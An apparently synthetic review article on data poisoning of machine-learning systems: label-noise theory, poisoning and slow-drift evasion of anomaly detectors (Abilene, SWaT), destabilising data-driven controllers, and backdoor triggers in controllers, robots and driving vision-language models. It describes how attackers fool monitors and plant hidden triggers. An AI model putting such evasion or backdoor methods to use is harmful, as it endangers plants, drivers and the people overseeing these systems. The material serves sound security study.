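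Diochnos shows that letting an adversary decide whether to flip each label makes matters no worse, as long as the records are picked at random. The malicious errors of Kearns and Li are much more harmful because the adversary can also change the case itself, and so turn a routine record into a false emergency.

Rare conditions still need a lot of data. Diochnos proves a classic theorem that gives a number of records that is always enough to find a good rule despite random label errors. This number grows with 1/ε². Choosing among 1,000 candidate rules with 95% confidence, at ε = 0.001 and η = 10%, gives a figure of about 33 million records. Fewer may be enough, but the example log has only 100,000.

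Many accidental errors are also unevenly spread. A pressure tap that plugs up in the cold may give wrong readings in every cold-weather emergency and correct ones all summer. The theory allows label errors to be more common in some conditions than in others, but only if the error rate stays below one half in every condition.

At the other extreme, an attacker knows which case the model will face next and alters only records of that case. Suppose there are d equally common cases, and the right answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Only 1/d of the records then bear on the targeted case, so an attacker who can alter a share η of the whole log can alter a share of about dη of those records. With 20 cases, altering 1% of the log means altering 20% of the records for the targeted case. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that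 the lowest achievable error rate is proportional to dη if one of the candidate rules fits the true data perfectly. It also proves that if none does, an attacker who can alter only a small share of the log can drive the error close to 100% for any algorithm that always returns the same rule from the same data.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that an algorithm can escape this limit by choosing its rule at random, with higher odds for rules that fit the data better. Altering a few records changes these odds only slightly, so the attacker cannot reliably switch the answer. The error then exceeds that of the best available rule by at most about √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 cases (d) and a budget of 0.01% (η), and ignoring constants, that is about 4.5 percentage points. However, the guarantee applies to the average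 error when cases occur as often as they do in the true data, so the algorithm could be wrong in every instance of an emergency that accounts for 0.2% of cases and still meet the guarantee.

### A short list and a few trusted records

An attacker who adds 1,800 false overflow records to the 200 true ones contaminates only 1.8% of the log but 90% of the overflow records, so neither the mean nor the median of those records is useful. Charikar and colleagues showed that if a share α of the records is true and the rest are arbitrary, an algorithm can return a list of roughly 1/α candidate answers, or about ten when 10% of the records are true, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list can be short because the true records form a cluster containing a share α of the data, and there is room for only about 1/α separate clusters of that size. The proofs require the true records to have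 limited spread, and for some problems, such as drawing a straight boundary between two classes, the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, asked what happens when the log contains several true groups of different sizes. Once the false records outnumber the smallest group, they can imitate further groups of the same size, and nothing in the data separates the imitations from the real ones. A list that is sure to include all k real groups must then have at least

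k + η ÷ (share of the smallest group)

entries. A plant with two routine states and one kind of leak has three real groups. If leaks make up 0.2% of the log and false records 1%, the list needs at least 3 + 5 = 8 entries, five of which may describe conditions that never happened. Dmitriev and colleagues also give an algorithm whose list is not much longer than this minimum when the groups are far enough apart.

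A controller given a list of eight answers still needs a way to choose one. Charikar and colleagues therefore also consider a small set of verified records, which somebody has carefully checked. They estimate informally that the number of verified records needed to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m, and they proved that a single one is enough for some problems. If the candidates for an overflow are "valve 0%" and "valve 100%", one verified record of a properly handled overflow is enough to choose between them.

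But that record has to come from an overflow. If an engineer verifies 100 records drawn at random from true operation, of which 0.2% are overflows, the sample has an 82% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the engineer would have to verify about 1,500. Seeking out the emergencies would take far less work, and the engineer could do this, for instance, by staging a few under supervision and keeping the results as protected data.

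### A detector that learns from what it accepts

So far the log has been fixed. With online retraining, the model has a say in what it learns from next, because a normal-only detector usually adds to its training data only the readings that it has accepted as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can exploit this in a very simple detector. It keeps a centre c, the average of its training readings, and accepts any new reading within a distance r of it. After accepting a reading x, it updates the centre:

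new c = c + (x − c) ÷ n

where n is the number of readings in its memory. The attacker can add readings but cannot alter those already stored.

The best reading for the attacker is the most extreme one that the detector will accept, at c + r. It moves the centre by r/n. The edge of the normal region moves with it, so the next false reading can lie slightly further out. After i such readings the centre has moved by

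r × i ÷ n

For example, a detector for a pressure gauge might have a centre of 50, a radius of 5 and a memory of 1,000 readings. Initially, a reading of 60 raises an alarm. Each false reading shifts the centre by 0.005 without raising an alarm. After 1,000 false readings, the centre is at 55 and the detector accepts 60 as normal.

A detector that never discards old readings is harder to shift, because each new reading counts for less as readings accumulate. The shift is at most r × ln(1 + i/n). Moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 false readings instead of 1,000, and moving it by three radii takes about 19,000 instead of 3,000. However, the detector also becomes slow to follow legitimate changes in the plant, which it is retrained to do.

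These figures assume that the attacker supplies every new reading. If the attacker supplies only a share η, the honest readings pull the centre back. Let s be the distance that the centre has already moved, and suppose that the honest readings still average the original value. The expected shift at the next reading is

(η × r − (1 − η) × s) ÷ n

The first term is how far the attacker's readings move the centre, and the second is how far the honest readings move it back. They balance at s = r × η/(1 − η), and on average the centre never moves further than this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the gauge's readings can raise the upper edge from 55 to about 55.26. To make the detector accept 60, the attacker would have to supply half of all readings.

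This calculation also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every honest reading. As the centre moves, some honest readings fall outside the region, so the attacker's share of the accepted readings grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that restores an earlier version and suspends retraining when the false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit. They proved that with a limit of 0.5%, an attacker with a 5% share can move the centre by at most 0.058 radii on average, compared with 0.053 in the simpler calculation.

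How much protection this gives depends on how far the abnormal condition lies from normal. Kloft and Laskov used recorded traffic to calculate the share of records an attacker would need for 20 kinds of attack on a web server. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal region, so shares of 5.5% to 15.2% were enough. In a simulation, the attack that needed the largest share failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, as the theory predicted. A burst pipe may lie many radii outside the normal region, too far for this kind of drift to hide it, but a slow leak may not.

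A drifting sensor can do the same without an attacker. All the readings come from the faulty sensor, so no accurate ones pull the centre back. If the error grows by v with each reading, the centre lags n × v behind, and without noise the detector raises no alarm as long as this lag is less than r. For the pressure gauge, any drift slower than 0.005 per reading goes undetected. At one reading an hour, the gauge could be wrong by 10 in about twelve weeks without raising an alarm.

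## Experiments on detectors of abnormal conditions

The detector in Kloft and Laskov's calculations consists of a centre and a radius. Detectors in real networks and plants monitor dozens of signals, which makes exact calculation hard. Researchers have therefore mostly added false records to the training data and counted how many attacks the retrained detector misses.

### Extra traffic on a research network

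*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment on internet traffic, using recordings from Abilene, a research network with 12 hubs. The recordings give the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without setting off the alarm.

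The detector uses principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of records. One pattern might be that traffic on most links rises by day and falls at night. The detector rebuilds each new measurement from four such patterns and raises an alarm if the part it cannot rebuild is too large. A sudden flood of traffic along one route fits none of the patterns, so that part is normally large.

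PCA selects patterns only by how much variance they capture, so an attacker can influence the selection by adding variance. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends fluctuating amounts of extra traffic along the route the flood will take. If the fluctuations are large enough, one of the patterns shifts towards that route. The detector can then reconstruct much of the flood from its patterns, and the remainder stays below the threshold.

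After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the route doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Rubinstein's dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, gives a sevenfold increase for the same 10%. An attacker who could see how busy the route was and added most traffic at the busiest times did better than one who added it at random. Giving the detector more patterns did not help it.

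Operators normally retrain such a detector every week, after removing whatever it flagged. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed in *Antidote* that an attacker can get round this by adding a little extra traffic at first and more each week, so that the patterns the detector learns drift gradually, as the centre does in Kloft and Laskov's detector. This took longer than a sudden attack but reached equally high missed-detection rates with far less extra traffic. In the 2008 experiments, growth of 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection.

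The same weakness can cause harm without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which routing outages, an ordinary kind of network fault, distorted the patterns that PCA learned as normal.

Poisoning can also make a detector raise too many alarms. In another experiment in Rubinstein's dissertation, a spam filter wrongly flagged 40% of legitimate mail after spam containing many ordinary words made up 1% of its training messages. Users would quickly notice such errors, but an operator may not notice that a detector is missing attacks until one succeeds.

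### A falsified sensor in a water plant

Later experiments on industrial detectors often use recordings from SWaT, the small water-treatment plant in Singapore, which purifies water in six stages. The recordings contain 51 signals from the plant's sensors, pumps and valves, sampled every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 staged attacks. In several of the attacks, a tank-level sensor gives a false reading, and the controller therefore lets the tank overflow or run dry.

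Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, asked whether an attacker could train a detector to accept such an attack. Their attacker controls a sensor but cannot reach the protected network behind it, so the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when the operator retrains it. Retraining uses only data that raised no alarm, so the false readings must not trigger the current version of the detector. The poisoned detector must also avoid false alarms during normal operation, because a burst of them would reveal the attack.

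The detector in these experiments is a reconstruction autoencoder. It raises an alarm only if its reconstruction error stays above the threshold for a certain time, so a brief spike does not set it off. Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs that search for a series of false readings leading from normal operation to the planned attack. One moves towards the attack in the largest steps the detector accepts. The other calculates how each change in the false readings would alter the retrained detector, and adjusts the readings accordingly.

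Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten of the recorded attacks, scaled down because the false readings were too extreme to hide at full size. Only four escaped detection. One of the four needed no poisoning because the smaller attack already produced an error below the threshold, and halving the threshold exposed it. The other three failed once the detector also monitored two related signals. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this type "cannot easily be manipulated". They suggested that the physical links between signals protect the detector, as when a false tank level conflicts with the flow into the tank.

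A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported nearly the opposite result. It tested the same type of detector and the same two search methods on seven SWaT attacks, with the detector rebuilding windows of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings. At least one of the search methods hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and window length.

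All three failures occurred with the longer windows and a threshold of 0.1, and all involved the same attack, in which a tank's reported level falls by one millimetre a second while the tank fills and overflows. At the usual threshold of 0.2, this attack was one of the easiest to hide, taking only one or two stretches of false readings. A slow change produces little error to begin with, so the detector needs little retraining to accept it.

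### Why the result changed

The 2021 paper does not discuss the 2020 result, so any explanation has to come from comparing the experiments. The number of signals does not explain the difference, because both papers include two attacks on the level sensor of the first tank in which the detector follows that sensor, the inflow, a valve and a pump. In 2020, neither program could hide either attack from this detector, even at reduced size, whereas in 2021 both programs hid both attacks at nearly every window length. Both experiments used a threshold of 0.2, on scales of the same width.

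A more likely reason is that the experimenters knew the true sensor readings in 2021 but not in 2020. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings from each attack but not the true readings they replaced, so the programs in 2020 had to work backwards from the attack to find a starting point. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues re-created each attack on a stretch of normal data, which gave them the true readings. A real attacker who controls a sensor would also know the true readings.

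The re-created attacks may also have been milder. In one original recording, the false level exceeded the highest level in the training data by 81% of the sensor's normal range. The re-created attacks never moved a reading by more than the width of that range. The two papers measure the size of an attack differently, so it is hard to say how much this mattered. But if either explanation is right, the 2020 result partly reflects the difficulty of working from the recordings, and is less reassuring about the detectors than it first seemed.

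The detector in the 2021 experiment was unusually tolerant, which weakens the result. Its threshold of 0.2, on readings scaled to a range of width 1, allowed errors of up to a fifth of a sensor's normal range. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could have been as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. They also tested a series of thresholds for one attack. Lower thresholds required more false data, and below a certain point neither program could hide the attack.

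The attacker also needs time, since the false data was often longer than the original training data. During a long attack, an operator may notice something, or ordinary changes in the plant may undo the poisoning. For these reasons, Kravchik and colleagues credit the detectors with "a certain inherent robustness", even though most of the attacks succeeded.

Both papers are limited by their use of recordings, which do not react to false readings. In a working plant, a falsified tank level also reaches the controller, which opens or closes a valve in response. This changes the flow and the true level, and some of these changes reach the detector. The poisoning may therefore disturb the plant and be detected before the main attack begins. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to recordings from two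 other water systems and to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant whose controllers do react. They report that the simulation showed how difficult it is to poison a system under active control. An attack that succeeds on a recording may therefore not work in a plant.

### Attack records in the training archive

False data can also enter a training set without passing a detector. When engineers build a detector for the first time, they have no earlier version to filter the archive. If someone forgets to label an attack, records its times wrongly or merges the wrong files, readings from the attack end up among the normal ones. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects eleven detectors meant to be trained only on normal data, using SWaT.

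They contaminated the training data in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise slightly changes some of the normal records. They added or changed a number of records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They repeated each condition three times, for a total of 396 contaminated training runs.

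After training, Ozbek and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold to give the best F1-score on a separate set of correctly labelled records, then tested the detector on further clean records. The table gives the results after clean training and the largest loss caused by any of the twelve contaminated conditions.

| Detector | What it checks in a new record | F1, clean training | Attack records missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
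|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | how well it can rebuild a window of 30 records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF (local outlier factor) | whether its surroundings are emptier than those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | the angles between directions to its 10 nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | how well it can rebuild a single record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
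| KNN (nearest neighbours) | the distance to its fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | whether it lies inside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | how well the main patterns rebuild it | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | how common each reading is, taken sensor by sensor | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | its distance from clusters of training records | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
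| Isolation forest | how few random cuts separate it from other records | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | its distance from a centre computed without the outermost records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores lost the most, so an engineer who chose by clean score would have picked one of the most fragile. Random injection at 1% reduced the F1-score of LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. PCA, the one-class SVM, HBOS and the isolation forest lost at most 0.068 in any condition.

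At their worst, LOF, KNN and ABOD had F1-scores between 0.20 and 0.22. An alarm that never stopped would score 0.22, because about 12% of the test records came from attacks and it would catch them all. By this measure, the three detectors had become no more useful than such an alarm. Each also missed more than 70% of attack records in at least one condition.

The plain autoencoder's score declined more gradually, reaching 0.566 with 10% random injection. The LSTM autoencoder's score was already near its lowest with 1% injection.

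Feature noise hardly affected any detector, but the noise was mild. It typically changed a reading by about 15% of that sensor's standard deviation, and it was as likely to raise the reading as to lower it. A drifting sensor or a plugged pressure tap gives errors in the same direction for weeks. Ozbek and colleagues did not test such errors and say that their result does not extend to them.

### Coarse detectors and fine ones

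Even after clean training, the four stable detectors missed between 29% and 42% of attack records. A detector can miss many of an attack's records and still detect the attack. An average SWaT attack lasts about 25 minutes and supplies some 1,500 records, so a detector that raises the alarm after ten minutes misses 40% of them. But a tank can overflow in ten minutes, and a detector could also have missed some attacks completely, which the averages would not show.

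The stability and the missed records probably have a common cause. HBOS describes each sensor separately with a ten-bar histogram of its readings. Contaminating the training data with 1% attack records barely changes the height of the bars. The histograms also cannot reveal an attack in which every reading is ordinary by itself and only the combination is wrong, such as a rising tank level while the inlet valve is closed. Each tree in the isolation forest uses only 256 training records. At 1% contamination, two or three of these come from attacks, which is too few to make attacks look common.

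LOF, KNN and ABOD compare a new record with the training records nearest to it, so they can detect small departures from normal. For the same reason, a few false records are enough to cause errors. In the earlier example of an overflowing tank, the training data included 200 true records to counter the false ones, whereas a normal-only detector has no true attack records to do so.

MCD's result is harder to explain, because it calculates its centre from the most tightly packed part of the data and so should be able to ignore a small group of attack records. Yet it lost more than PCA, which has no such protection. Its scores also varied more than most between repetitions, even after clean training. Ozbek and colleagues tuned PCA and the one-class SVM but left MCD at its default settings, and they warn against using the ranking to judge each type of detector.

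### Near-copies of the test attacks

Judging from the description of the method, the design of the experiment may also exaggerate how fragile some detectors are. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the SWaT records at random, using 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for testing, so two records taken one second apart can end up in different parts. The researchers acknowledge this but do not measure its effect.

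LOF, KNN and ABOD each trained on 50,000 records. If 1% of these came from attacks, each detector trained on about 500 attack records, or about 14 for each of the 36 attacks. With one record per second, a test record from an attack would on average be about 55 seconds from the nearest injected record of the same attack. Many SWaT attacks hold a sensor at a fixed false value, and tank levels change slowly, so the two records may be almost identical.

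This would be enough to explain the collapse of KNN, which scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. If the training set contains 14 records from the same attack, the fifth-nearest is probably one of them, and the distance is small. The experiment would then show that KNN misses an attack included in its training data, but little about how it handles a new one.

The comparison between the two kinds of injection fits this explanation. At low budgets, similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection, even though it selects records that look normal. Records picked at random come from nearly all the attacks, whereas those closest to the average probably come from only a few, so most of the test attacks would have no near-copies in the training set. The harm from similarity-targeted injection became severe for LOF, KNN and ABOD at the 10% budget,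 where the injected records amount to about 72% of all the attack records available for training and so must include most of the attacks.

Ozbek and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a record close to the overall average may not be close to any particular records in the representation a given detector uses, and that random injection introduces a wider variety of attack states. Both this explanation and the previous one may be correct. An experiment that injected records from some attacks and tested the detectors on other attacks could distinguish between them.

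The random division may also have made the clean scores of these detectors too high. A normal test record is likely to have near-copies among the normal training records, so a detector that compares a record with its neighbours will rarely raise a false alarm on it. In a working plant, the detector has to classify readings from days that are not in its training data. If the clean scores are too high, the measured fall in scores under poisoning is also too large.

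The near-copy explanation does not apply in the same way to the LSTM autoencoder, which trained and tested on separate stretches of time. Ozbek and colleagues took its test data from the second half of the attack recording, but they drew the attack records injected into its training data at random from all the attacks, apparently including those in the second half. The detector may therefore have trained on some of the records used to test it. It also works on sequences, and randomly sampled records do not form a natural sequence when joined together. Either problem could have contributed to the sharp fall at 1%.

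The measured damage is probably also smaller than it would be in practice, because Ozbek and colleagues adjusted each contaminated detector's threshold with correctly labelled examples of attacks. Most plants have few such examples or none. An operator who set the threshold using the contaminated archive instead might raise it until the injected attack records stopped causing alarms.

The experiment still represents the danger to plants fairly well for abnormal conditions that repeat, as some do. A leak that began before the training period and continues afterwards produces near-copies of its own readings, and an intruder may use the same method twice. For a fault or an attack that the archive has never contained, the true loss for LOF, KNN and ABOD could be much smaller than the loss in the table.

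### PCA in 2008 and in 2026

PCA was easy to poison in the experiments on Abilene but was among the most stable detectors on SWaT. Ozbek and colleagues cite the earlier work but do not try to reconcile the results. Most of the difference probably comes from how the false data relate to the way PCA works.

PCA follows variance, and the variance that false data add depends on how many records they affect. If a deviation of size θ is present in a share η of the records and absent from the rest, the variance it adds is

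η × (1 − η) × θ²

In the simplest attack on Abilene, extra traffic of size θ was present in about half of the five-minute intervals, which adds a variance of about 0.25 × θ². A deviation of the same size in 1% of the records adds about 0.01 × θ², or 25 times less. At the 10% budget on SWaT, the injected records make up 9.1% of the final training set, so a deviation of that size adds about 0.08 × θ², roughly a third of the variance on Abilene.

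The direction of the added variance also matters. Rubinstein and colleagues put all the extra traffic on the route that the attacker planned to flood, so all the added variance was in the same direction. The SWaT attacks affect different sensors in different parts of the plant, so their variance is spread over many directions and may not be large enough in any one of them to change the main patterns much.

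The two experiments also use different measures. The 24% on Abilene is the missed-detection rate for the flood that the attacker had prepared for. The SWaT figures are averages over all the attacks, so PCA could have stopped detecting one of them without much change in the average. Poisoning also had less room to lower the detection rate on SWaT, where PCA already missed 31% of attack records after clean training, compared with 4% of floods on Abilene.

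Ozbek and colleagues conclude that PCA and the one-class SVM offer a good balance of accuracy, stability and computing requirements. Their results support this for an archive that contains a few mislabelled attacks. But they did not test false records designed to exploit a particular detector, and the experiments on Abilene show how badly PCA can do against those. An operator who expects a capable intruder therefore cannot rely on the stability that PCA showed on SWaT.

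## Experiments on controllers and driving systems taught to act wrongly

A poisoned controller can hurt people without any other failure because it sets the valve or the steering itself, whereas when a poisoned detector misses an attack, something else must also go wrong before anyone is hurt.

### From a log to a control rule

Engineers traditionally design a controller by building a mathematical model of the plant, then using it to calculate a rule for which input to apply in each state. Direct data-driven control leaves out the model and calculates the rule from logged inputs and outputs.

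Suppose a controller must hold a chemical reactor at a set temperature. The reaction gives off more heat when the reactor is hot, so any deviation from the target grows unless the controller counteracts it. The log has two entries. A negative input means cooling.

| Deviation now | Input | Deviation one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | −10 | 2 |

Without cooling, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and each unit of cooling lowers the next deviation by one degree. The rule "input = −1.2 × deviation" therefore removes a deviation in one step. A direct method finds this rule by mixing the log entries. It looks for weights that make the first column add up to 1 and the last column to something close to 0. Here the weights are −0.02 and 0.12:

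first column: −0.02 × 10 + 0.12 × 10 = 1

last column: −0.02 × 12 + 0.12 × 2 = 0

input column: −0.02 × 0 + 0.12 × (−10) = −1.2

The mixed input is the rule. The method relies on the plant being linear, so that a mixture of causes produces the same mixture of effects.

Every number in the rule comes from the log, so an error in the log becomes an error in the action. Suppose the thermometer read 5 degrees too high at the end of the second entry, so that the log shows 7 instead of 2. Cooling then appears half as strong as it is, and the same calculation gives "input = −2.4 × deviation". On the real reactor, this rule turns a deviation of 10 into −12, then 14.4, then −17.3. The false reading has made the control loop unstable, so disturbances grow instead of dying away.

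### Small changes to tuning records

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, by Alessio Russo and Alexandre Proutiere, was to their knowledge the first study of what happens when an attacker chooses such errors. Its main experiment simulated a flexible transmission, a standard test problem in digital control, and used logs of 512 samples. The controller had six adjustable numbers. The tuning method picks the numbers that bring the controller closest to producing the logged inputs, assuming the plant had already been behaving as the designer wants. The attacker knew this method and could read and alter the whole log, but did not know the plant.

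Russo and Proutiere limited the overall size of the changes relative to the recorded signals. When the data came from an experiment that varied the input at random, changes of 10% to the inputs and 5.7% to the outputs made the loop unstable in 75% of 512 simulations. Raising the limit on the inputs to 20% increased this share to 89%. Random noise added to the inputs at the same 20% limit hardly affected performance.

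Another log came from a simpler experiment, in which the input was switched on once and then off. Changing the logged inputs by 20% and the outputs by 1% destabilised 47% of the loops, but when the output changes rose to 5.7%, the share fell to under 2%. This is probably because the attack maximised the tuning error, and a badly tuned controller may still be stable. An attacker who aimed directly at instability might therefore have destabilised more loops than these figures show.

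When the attacker left the inputs unchanged, at most one loop in 512 became unstable. Russo and Proutiere suggest that strictly checking the input log would therefore reduce the damage. This is practical because the operator chose the inputs and can keep a copy. But this protection seems to depend on the tuning method. Russo and Proutiere also attacked a direct method, of the kind used in the reactor example, on a simulated batch reactor with inputs of typical size 1. In preliminary results, changes of 0.001 to the recorded outputs were enough to destabilise the reactor.

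When the log held 50 samples instead of 15, smaller changes to the inputs made the batch reactor unstable. The experiment limited the change to each entry separately, so a longer log probably just gave the attacker more entries to change.

### A log that defeats every design

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (April 2026) proved that, for linear plants whose full state is measured, the attacker does not need to know how the engineer will calculate the controller. Their attacker does not know the plant either, and changes only the recorded states.

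The attack makes the plant's disturbances appear to grow or shrink at a different rate. In the reactor example, subtracting twice the first column from the last turns 12 into −8 and 2 into −18. In the altered log, a deviation of 10 becomes −8 without any input. To cancel this apparent response, the designer chooses "input = 0.8 × deviation", which heats the reactor when it is already too hot, so the true deviation doubles at every step.

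A more cautious design would not have helped. Whatever rule the designer chooses,

true growth factor = apparent growth factor + 2

A stable design needs an apparent factor between −1 and 1. The shift of 2 puts the true factor between 1 and 3, so the deviation grows. If the shift were 1, the true factor would lie between 0 and 2, and some designs would still work. Digge and colleagues proved that 2 is the exact threshold for this kind of alteration. They tested the alteration on the same batch reactor model, which has four states and two inputs, with a log of 15 steps. The design software reported a stable controller, but the simulated plant diverged. Moderate measurement noise did not prevent this.

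The attack requires a very large alteration, twice the size of the recorded state. In a continuous log the alteration is even larger, because each step starts where the last one ended and the changes accumulate. In the simulation, the false record grew exponentially and was far from the true one after a few steps. The false log is consistent with a possible plant, so Digge and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect. But an engineer who knows what temperatures the reactor can reach would probably reject such a log immediately.

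Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, considered a designer who checks the log by calculating an anomaly score, which measures how badly the log fits the best-fitting plant among those the designer considers possible. They identified which alterations leave this score unchanged. A simple one reverses the sign of every recorded state. In the reactor example, the altered log still fits a linear plant perfectly, but cooling appears to raise the temperature. The designer therefore reverses the rule to "input = 1.2 × deviation", and the true deviation grows by a factor of 2.4 per step.

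One experiment simulated a suspension system with a log of 15 steps. With clean data, the slowest-fading disturbance shrank to 0.924 times its size at each step. After poisoning, disturbances grew by a factor of 2.674 per step, while the anomaly score stayed effectively at zero. An earlier attack that altered the data by a similar amount produced growth of only 1.234 times per step and raised the score to about 22,000.

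This attacker has to know a lot, including the plant, the design method and the score. In this experiment, the alterations also had to be large to destabilise the loop without being detectable from the score. When Tsuboi and colleagues restricted them to about 40% of their original size, the loop stayed stable. The earlier attack could destabilise it with changes one sixteenth as large, but these raised the score to about 3,000.

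The proof assumes that the designer has no prior knowledge of how the inputs affect the plant. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* makes a similar assumption for its impossibility results. An engineer who knows only that cooling lowers the temperature would notice the reversed signs at once, but might miss subtler alterations.

### What the simulations leave out

The suspension model takes ten steps per second, so a growth factor of 2.674 per step means that a disturbance grows almost 19,000-fold in one second. A real suspension would hit its stops first. Similarly, valves cannot open beyond 100%, and motors have a maximum force. The simulations by Russo and Proutiere, Digge and colleagues, and Tsuboi and colleagues contain no such limits. In a real plant, limits make the size of the harm depend on details that the models omit. An unstable controller is still unsafe within those limits,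 since a valve that slams between open and shut can also do damage.

The simulations also lack interlocks (separate devices that shut equipment down when a reading crosses a fixed limit) and operators who could switch to manual control. Engineers normally test a new controller under supervision, and they would probably notice within minutes if it were unstable in every condition. A controller that works properly until a particular condition occurs could pass the test.

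### Controllers that fail on cue

In *BADControl*, presented in August 2026, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in two widely used types of controller. A PID controller reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. An LQR controller minimises a weighted total of error and control effort. Both have only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers often tune from logged data.

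The backdoor uses resonance. A poisoned controller overreacts to disturbances of one particular rhythm, just as a child's swing goes higher when pushed at the right rhythm. In simulated highway driving, the attacker's car repeatedly slowed down and sped up in front of a second car, which followed at a steady distance. The victim's car was third in line. Its cruise control responded late and too strongly, and it ran into the second car.

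How often the attack caused a crash depended on how hard the attacker accelerated and braked. With maximum acceleration and braking of 0.5 to 3 metres per second squared, the victim crashed in 33% of simulations with the PID controller and 78% with the LQR controller. With maximums of 3.5 to 5, it always crashed. The same manoeuvres never caused a crash when the controller was clean. In a lane-keeping test, patches on the road disturbed the car's estimate of its position in the lane. A car with a poisoned PID controller crossed the lane marking by 62% of its width, or 43% with LQR, whereas a car with a clean controller only touched the marking.

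In an analysis of the lane-keeping system, Burbano and colleagues altered 10% of the log's entries, each by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the log. This raised the greatest amplification at any frequency from 1 to about 2.5. The changes were far smaller than those Digge and colleagues needed, but the attacker here has a model of the vehicle, knows the tuning method, and only has to make the controller fail at one frequency.

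The manoeuvre also did not have to be exact, since random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes. Drivers in dense traffic also brake and accelerate repeatedly, so they might trigger such a backdoor by accident, though Burbano and colleagues did not test this.

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, is open to the same kind of attack. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They added a trigger, a printed patch on the floor, to 5% of the training steps. Without the patch, the poisoned robot reached its goal in 89.1% of runs, compared with 91.1% for a clean one. When the patch was in view, the poisoned robot took the action the attacker had chosen, such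 as turning or driving straight ahead, in 83.5% of runs.

Huang and colleagues poisoned the steps with the most influence on learning. When they instead poisoned the same number of steps at random, the success rate under the trigger fell sharply, to 51.6%.

### Triggers that belong on the road

A printed patch is easy to notice, so other researchers have looked for triggers that are less likely to raise suspicion. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) used two traffic cones in a particular arrangement to make a lane detector misplace the lane boundaries. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested cones on closed roads by day and night, and the error occurred in 57% of 100 photographs. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%.

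Several attacks target models that interpret camera images in words and advise the driving system. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon led to sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, with a false activation rate of 0.3%. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combined graffiti with a trigger in the language of the instructions. Poisoning 2.5% of the training data gave an average success rate of 90% and no false activations. (Backdoors in purely textual language models belong to the next section.)

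A model can also be taught to respond slowly. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used reflections in the camera image as the trigger. When a reflection appeared, the model gave extremely long answers, which could delay a decision to brake. Its accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

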